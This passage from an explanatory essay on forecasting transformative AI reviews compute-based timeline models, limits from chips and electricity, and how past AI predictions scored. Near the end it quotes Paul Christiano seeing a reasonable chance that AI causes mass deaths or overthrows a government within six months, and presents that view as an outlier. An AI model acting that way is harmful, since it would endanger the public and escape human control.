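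How far such an error moves the date depends on how fast everything else grows. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, rising spending and falling prices multiply physical computing power by about 1.9 a year. If effective compute must still grow by ten orders of magnitude, the gap between GPT-3 and the genome anchor, then algorithms that improve 1.3-fold a year make it grow 2.4-fold a year, and the wait is 26 years. With threefold algorithmic improvement, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year and the wait is 13 years. If physical computing power also keeps growing at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, the wait falls to just under ten years.

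The algorithmic parameter therefore accounts for most of the difference in this example, though the slower spending growth that Cotra expected after 2025 also contributes. She also capped the total improvement in algorithms at about a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach that cap in little more than four years.

Davidson's 2023 model added recursive self-improvement to Cotra's framework. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The interactive version of the model starts with full automation of the economy in 2040. Entering the measured growth rates moves that date to late 2034, and also lowering the computing requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³² moves it to late 2028. About half of the twelve-year shift comes from better data, and the rest comes from a new opinion about the requirement, which depends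 on a rough guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

A model can thus be right about most of its trends and still give a date that is wrong by decades, because growth compounds and the parameter its author studied least affects the date as much as the others do. It is not yet known whether Cotra's date was that far off. Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gives 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The post-mortem shows that one of Cotra's inputs was badly wrong and that correcting it gives an earlier date within her framework.

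### Whether the anchors bear on the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the framework in 2021, calling it "a trick that never works". He thought that training a network as large as a brain would not by itself produce general intelligence, so the anchors were of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

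The history of the method gives him some support. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec used the brain's computing speed to predict AGI in 2010, and that in 1999 he changed the year to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. The method has produced dates 30 years apart, so its results depend a lot on the judgement of the person using it, even if one of the dates turns out to be right.

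Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions she had not made. He said she had not claimed to know how developers would build transformative AI, or argued that her compute estimates should settle anyone's overall timeline. Epoch AI describes a looser way to use the result, which is to treat the year when developers could afford to train one enormous model as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Training such a model is a brute-force route, and developers may find a cheaper one first.

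Events since 2020 have settled part of this dispute in Cotra's favour. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that AI improved largely because companies used more computing power, and that researchers can measure better methods as multipliers on that power. Alexander found this framework deeply unintuitive when he first read the report. But nobody can yet check whether any of the anchors correctly estimates how much computing power transformative AI will need. Alexander's comment that the anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go is only an impression.

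The choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, which take 34 years to cross at 2.4-fold annual growth and under 13 years at 10.7-fold. Yudkowsky's objection therefore matters most if growth slows, because the choice of anchor can then move the forecast date by decades.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. One of Cotra's sources was a 21-year record of software for scheduling and similar optimisation problems. The time needed to solve a fixed set of problems halved every 13 months, which is 1.9-fold progress a year. A survey of six older fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, and the slowest of these is equivalent to 1.3-fold progress a year. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data have cut the cost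 of developing recent AI models about threefold a year. A separate estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on their capability index, was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen faster still. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that it falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. The five- to tenfold estimate includes the effects of cheaper chips and of smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, so it is not a substitute for the threefold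 rate for training.

Uncertainty about algorithms affects the date less when computing power is growing fast. If algorithms improve between twofold and fivefold a year and physical computing power grows 3.6-fold, an increase of ten orders of magnitude takes 8 to 12 years. With Cotra's 1.9-fold growth in computing power, it takes 10 to 18 years. Both calculations treat better algorithms as a simple multiplier, which may be wrong if some methods help only very large models or certain kinds of task.

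### Money, chips and electricity

Physical computing power cannot grow 3.6-fold a year for long without enormous spending. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, as it did for years, a dollar buys 1.43 times as much each year. To sustain 3.6-fold growth, developers would then have to spend about 2.5 times as much on the largest training run each year as they did the year before, unless runs get longer. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest run in four years would cost $40 billion. The cost would reach $300 billion after a little over six years. That is about 1% of American output, the level at which Cotra expected spending to stop rising faster than the economy.

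So far, revenue has grown fast enough to support such spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it grew at a pace equivalent to eightfold a year. Much of the latest increase came from Anthropic, and Todd doubts that its first-quarter pace can last, because there are not enough chips to serve that many customers.

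Prices also suggest a shortage. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, the first sharp increase after years of decline. He leaves open whether the rise was temporary or the start of a trend. Even if prices only stopped falling, spending would have to grow 3.6-fold a year to maintain the growth in computing power, and the $1 billion run would reach $300 billion in about four and a half years. But Todd expects rising prices to attract more investment in data centres, which would ease the shortage after a delay.

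Electricity is another limit. xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 in a data centre with 200,000 AI chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs about 280 megawatts. If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run of 2029 would need about 12 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. This assumes that training runs stay the same length and that chips do 40% more work per watt each year.

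Rough estimates from 2025 suggest that electricity would seriously constrain a single training run at around 10²⁹ operations, and that shortages of chips and training data would do so at around 10³⁰. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the largest run grew 3.6-fold a year from there, it would reach the first limit in mid-2029 and the others in 2031. Developers could get round some of these obstacles, for example by spreading a run over several sites, so growth would become difficult at those dates but would not necessarily stop.

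### Ord's case for an earlier slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra computing power will produce smaller gains well before physical limits apply. He expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027 and guesses that scaling will then help about half as much as it did before. His argument concerns reasoning models, which have driven much recent progress. Developers can improve these models by using more reinforcement learning in training or more *inference*, the computing a model does each time it answers.

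Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the gains from inference and reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much computing power for inference raised scores on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised them from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, scores rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

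Such increases were cheap while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it adds 1% to the cost of the initial training on text, a tenfold increase raises that to only 10%. Once it costs as much as the initial training, as xAI's charts suggest it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase. For Grok 4, that would require five new data centres for every chip in the original data centre and five years of the world's electricity.

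Developers can still use more computing for inference, but they have to pay for it every time somebody uses the model. Ord does not see an easy way back to larger initial training either. He told 80,000 Hours that each halving of a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing. However, this error is a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text, and models gained many practical abilities while it fell only modestly. Ord's figure therefore does not show how much more useful the next hundredfold increase in computing would make models.

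Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In a separate study at much smaller scales, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost almost nothing.

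The falling cost of inference also weakens Ord's argument. If a task takes 100 times as much inference as customers will pay for, costs that fall five- to tenfold a year would close the gap in two to three years. Epoch AI adds that this fall may slow, because very small models may never work well as general agents and benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of models trained to imitate larger ones.

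Ord expected the main slowdown to come later and thought that one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was still affordable, so continued progress in 2026 does not refute him. It does count against his claim that larger initial training had stalled. Mythos was clearly more capable than Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic also charged about five times as much for it, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times larger.

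### What slower growth does to the date

Many people with short timelines argue that transformative AI will probably arrive while inputs are growing fast or else take much longer. Suppose the effective compute needed for transformative AI is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten factors of ten. Each tenfold increase then adds ten percentage points to the chance that it has arrived. At present growth rates, the chance rises by about ten points a year and reaches 50% in just under five years. If physical computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the chance would rise by about five points a year and take more than ten years to reach 50%.

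A slowdown could also be partial. The table shows what happens if growth in physical computing power slows by half, from doubling every 6.5 months to doubling every 13. The result is the same if growth doesn't slow but each increase helps half as much, as Ord expects. Speed is measured in factors of ten a year.

| Physical computing power | Algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Speed compared with now | Years to gain five factors of ten |
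|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as now | As now | 11-fold | 100% | 4.8 |
| Growth halves | As now | 5.7-fold | 73% | 6.6 |
| Growth halves | Slows by a quarter | 4.3-fold | 62% | 7.9 |
| Growth halves | Halves | 3.3-fold | 50% | 9.7 |
| Stops growing | As now | 3-fold | 46% | 10.5 |
| Stops growing | Stops | None | 0% | Never |

The effect of a slowdown depends mostly on whether algorithmic progress needs growing computing power. If it does not, halving the growth of computing power slows overall progress by about a quarter and delays a five-year forecast by less than two years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the wait doubles to ten years. Some dependence is likely, because researchers need chips to test new ideas and the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models.

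Forecasters cannot tell from past growth rates how strongly algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing power, because computing power for training grew rapidly throughout the period in which researchers measured the threefold rate. Moore's and Wright's laws similarly made the same predictions while production of most technologies grew steadily. A forecaster who assumes that the threefold rate will continue after growth in computing power slows is therefore applying it to conditions in which nobody has measured it.

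## How past AI forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score Cotra's date for transformative AI, because most of the years she considered likely are still to come. But forecasters have made many smaller predictions about AI, such as what a benchmark score would be at the end of a given year, and the dates for many of these have passed. The argument from track record relies on how those predictions scored.

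### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs *resolution criteria*, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the event happened. "AI will soon change how people work" has none, so it can hardly be proved wrong. Even careful criteria can break down. In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

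Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Checking this takes many forecasts, and good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely than others. Someone who knows that a third of the events in a group happen can be well calibrated by giving each a 33% chance.

The *Brier score* also rewards confidence in the right answer. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

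Forecast of 80%, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Forecast of 30%, event happens: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute now converts this score to a percentage. On that scale, always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%.

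A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. The best test compares several forecasters on the same questions, but the State of AI Report chose its own questions and had no competitors.

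Many well-known AI forecasts are stories or single dates without probabilities, so they have no Brier score, but their errors still have a direction. A forecast was *too fast* if AI reached some point later than predicted or had less effect than predicted, and *too slow* in the opposite case.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Three founders of AI research repeatedly expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and another would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970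 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

People remember some AI forecasts partly because they failed so badly. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a broader sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 AI predictions in their database, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. They reduced each timeline to a single year and measured how far it was from the date of the prediction. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like other people's, and recent predictions looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives.

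The database leaves out people who thought the question too uncertain to publish a date, so it may make the field look more confident than it was. It also doesn't show that predictions of 15 to 25 years are always wrong, since one made in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037.

The forecasts that Legg and Kurzweil based on the brain's computing speed will also be tested soon. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Legg has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 since 2001, and Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. The project thinks both predictions have held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. Neither forecast has resolved, so this is an opinion about how plausible the dates look now.

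### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

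Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the results language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
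| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If each result counts as an event that happened, the experts' average Brier score is 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but that comparison is harsh because a benchmark score can fall anywhere in a wide range, and a sensible forecaster would rarely give any one part of it as much as 50%. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so the three results are closer to one big surprise than to three.

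The participants were even further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

The institute has since found the same tendency in its standing panel. Recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

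### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey asked a very different group to forecast a single year of progress. Its 421 respondents, most of whom found it through social media or the site's newsletter, were mainly junior people with some AI experience. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reported them. The starting scores include o3's, which OpenAI announced while the survey was still open.

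| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
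| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts had no consistent bias. Two were almost exactly right, one overestimated progress and two underestimated it. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents seem to have guessed from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

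The forecast for annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

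However, the respondents overestimated the change in public opinion. They expected the share of Americans most worried about technology to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.2.

The survey used OpenAI's ratings of its own models to measure potential harms. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The weapons forecast was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much a model could help people with little training. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to show much about skill. The questions also didn't cover whether anyone would actually be harmed.

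Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who gave later dates. One participant graded their own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. That is the reverse of the common belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's usefulness.

### Survey medians and Metaculus

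Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date barely moved in the 2022 survey, to 2060, then dropped 13 years to 2047 in 2023 and reached 2042 in December 2024. The 50% date for automating every occupation moved later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, before falling to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024.

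Those dates are too distant to score, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for smaller milestones. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT and its successors could arguably do this by 2023, so the forecast was about three years too late. The AI Futures Project notes that question wording also changed answers considerably in the 2023 survey, depending on whether researchers were asked how likely a milestone was by a fixed year or in what year it would reach a fixed probability.

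Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously. In 2020 its users' median date for AGI, under the four-part test that includes robotics, was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the median had moved up to 2031. Over the next 19 months, during rapid progress on benchmarks, it moved later, reaching October 2032 in July 2026. AGI was thus forecast to be about six years away both at the end of 2024 and in July 2026.

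### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It forecasts events for each year from 2022 to 2026, including the spread of chatbots and increasingly expensive training runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone who didn't check the date could take it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history.

Kokotajlo predicted some capabilities and policies too late and one effect on society too early. The American chip controls came sooner than he expected, as did an AI that could beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy, which arrived in late 2022 instead of 2025. He also expected AI propaganda to become powerful, but an *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than feared, according to a post on Second Thoughts.

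*What 2026 Looks Like* gave no probabilities, and nobody agreed in advance what would count as a correct prediction, so a sympathetic reader can grade it generously. Kokotajlo, who wrote it, has called it "basically entirely intuition-based", so its successes can't be credited simply to trend extrapolation.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, made more precise predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted. They estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, and in July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%. An August update by Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

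The scenario's accuracy varied widely across measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the forecasters' published graph, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario.

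The total depends on how one combines these measures. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep it from dominating. They had also lowered their estimate of *uplift*, how many times more a developer produces with AI help than without it. Replying to a critic on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this revision was the main reason for one score of 17%, and that slow growth in uplift mattered less.

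An outside assessment from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable. It judged that everything the scenario predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September. Since the scenario came out in April, a one-month delay means progress ran at roughly 80% of the predicted pace.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo also found most of the scenario's descriptive predictions on track. As predicted, AI agents became impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the real gap was two months at most. Lifland and Kokotajlo also acknowledge that one passage, about training models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario appeared.

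Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the measured pace to revise the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this advance would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

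Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record so far. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind.

### Sceptics' predictions

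Some forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess. Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, proved him wrong in 1997 by beating the world champion.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam within three months. That one result didn't settle the bet, but AI had clearly improved faster than he expected.

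Other sceptical forecasts have done better. At the start of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI that year and that companies would hype AI agents that remained unreliable outside narrow uses. Both predictions were broadly correct. However, *AI 2027* also predicted unreliable agents and no AGI in 2025, so these successes don't show that Marcus's view of AI is better than Kokotajlo's. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* can't be scored because it gave no measure or date.

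Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027 will soon provide a more informative test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* states a more precise version of this prediction and gives it about a 6% chance. This 6% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.004 if powerful AI in this sense doesn't arrive in time, and 0.88 if it does.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

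Forecasters' revisions are also part of their record. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past median dates for AGI from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, some reconstructed from old comments. In recent years both have used "AGI" to mean AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

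| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast 29 years earlier, partly because he had badly underestimated how well AI models would score on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Kokotajlo made his largest shift before that, moving his median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020. Both moved their medians to later dates during 2025.

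In December 2025 the group's newer model, which predicts that AI will contribute less to AI development, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Several newspapers then exaggerated how much Kokotajlo had changed his mind. They compared 2027, the year he had once thought most likely, with newer medians, some of which came from Lifland's settings for the model. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by two to three years since April.

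In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. Lifland's median for an automated coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. By August the medians were January 2030 for Lifland, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and November 2027 for Kokotajlo. The ranges were still wide. Lifland gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

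METR's findings at Anthropic led all the forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

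If the 1.7 is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. The group, which critics accuse of expecting too much too soon, would then have greatly underestimated the speed of progress on its central question. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3, and at that level the model's error would be much smaller. Lifland and colleagues have not yet worked out why their model was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress.

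### The spread in late 2026

The most recent forecasts still range from 2027, for Lifland and colleagues' superhuman AI researcher, to 2050, for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines it. Metaculus gives 2032 and AI Impacts' respondents give 2042. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is seven years later than the year in the title of *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote.

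Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that AI causes mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. The article describes this view as an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters.

The table lists the main forecasts that have resolved at least in part.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Error |
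|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | Computer chess champion within ten years | 1958 | 1997 | Too fast by 29 years |
| Simon | Machines can do any human work within twenty years | 1965 | Had not happened by 1985 | Too fast |
| Minsky | Artificial intelligence substantially solved within a generation | 1967 | Did not happen in that time | Too fast |
| Hofstadter | No chess-only program will beat everyone | 1979 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | Too slow |
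| AI Impacts respondents | Good high-school essays by 2026 | 2016 | Arguably by 2023 | Too slow by about three years |
| Kokotajlo | Chip controls in mid-2024, Diplomacy in 2025 | 2021 | Both in late 2022 | Too slow |
| Kokotajlo | Powerful AI propaganda | 2021 | Less effective than feared | Too fast |
| Tournament experts | 21% to 44% for three benchmark results | 2022 | All three happened | Too slow |
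| Tournament superforecasters | 7% to 20% for the same results | 2022 | All three happened | Too slow, by more |
| Caplan | No AI gets A grades on five of six exams before 2029 | 2023 | A on one exam within three months | Too slow so far |
| AI Digest respondents | Five benchmark scores for 2025 | 2024–25 | Two close, two higher, one lower | Mixed |
| AI Digest respondents | Combined revenue of $16 billion | 2024–25 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
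| AI Digest respondents | 2% of Americans most worried about technology | 2024–25 | 0.6% | Too fast |
| Marcus | No AGI and unreliable agents in 2025 | 2025 | Broadly correct | Little or none |
| *AI 2027* | Detailed scenario for 2025 | 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | Too fast |
| Ge and colleagues | Single S-curve with a ceiling under five hours | 2026 | METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 | Too slow |
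| Kokotajlo's version of the model | Under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | 2026 | 1.7-fold, inferred from METR's estimates | Too slow, if the estimates are right |

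## Whether past accuracy supports a forecast of transformative AI

In recent years, forecasters who expected AI to improve quickly have mostly been more accurate than those who expected it to stall. Their record supports a forecast of transformative AI only if success at predicting test scores carries over to predicting a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### What the benchmark gains rule out

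Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. It multiplies the probability each hypothesis had beforehand by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Probability it gave to the observed gains | Product | Probability afterwards |
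|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress soon stalls | 40% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Tests keep improving, but transformative AI is not near | 40% | 70% | 28% | 56% |
| Transformative AI is near | 20% | 90% | 18% | 36% |

The products add up to 50%, so dividing each by 50% gives the last column. The probability that transformative AI is near rises from 20% to 36%, almost entirely because a stall has become unlikely. Ruling out a stall would have raised it to 33% even if the gains had been equally likely under the other two hypotheses. Between those two, the odds against transformative AI being near fall only slightly, from 2:1 to about 1.6:1.

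The result depends most on the 70%. Someone who thinks such gains would be surprising unless transformative AI were near might put that figure at 30%, and would end up at 53% instead of 36%. But some people who expect slow change also expect test scores to improve. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

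Separating the two surviving hypotheses requires an observation that is much more likely under one than the other. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any job from 2022 end to end. Suppose the chance that AI does several common office jobs unsupervised within two years is 60% if transformative AI is near, 10% if only the tests keep improving, and 5% if progress stalls. Seeing this happen would raise the probability that transformative AI is near from 36% to 78%. If it didn't happen within two years, the probability would return to its starting value of 20%. For people who expect AI to automate its own research before other work, a lasting, AI-driven speedup in AI progress would be a similar test.

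### Luck and repeated guesses

Many people publish forecasts about AI, and some will seem skilled by luck. Suppose 200 people each make five yes-or-no forecasts. Four of them have real skill and a 50% chance of getting all five right, while the other 196 are guessing. On average, two skilled forecasters and about six guessers will have perfect records, so someone with a perfect record has about a one in four chance of being skilled.

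Judging forecasters by what they predict after they become known avoids this problem. If those eight people make five more forecasts each, anyone who again gets all five right has an 84% chance of being skilled. Daniel Kokotajlo became known for his 2021 scenario, so *AI 2027* is the better test of his skill. Progress in 2025 was 65% to 75% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. That accuracy is hard to attribute to luck, given how detailed the scenario was, so it is evidence of skill at forecasting AI capabilities about a year ahead.

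Many correct forecasts can also follow from a single correct guess. Someone who guessed that more computing power would keep improving language models would have been right about mathematics, coding and exam questions. If every pair of n forecasts has errors with correlation ρ, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasts are as informative as 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand are as informative as fewer than two. The research organisation Rethink Priorities raises the same problem for long-range forecasting in general, because the pandemic probably caused errors in many predictions made in 2015 on otherwise unrelated topics.

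Defenders of the record can reply that this one guess was the important one. Whether scaling would keep working was a central disagreement about AI, and people who got it right early showed better judgement than those who did not. This is fair, but it credits them with only one good call. That call was also about whether capabilities would keep improving, so its success mainly lowers the probability of a stall, as the benchmark gains did in the example.

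### From next year's scores to unprecedented events

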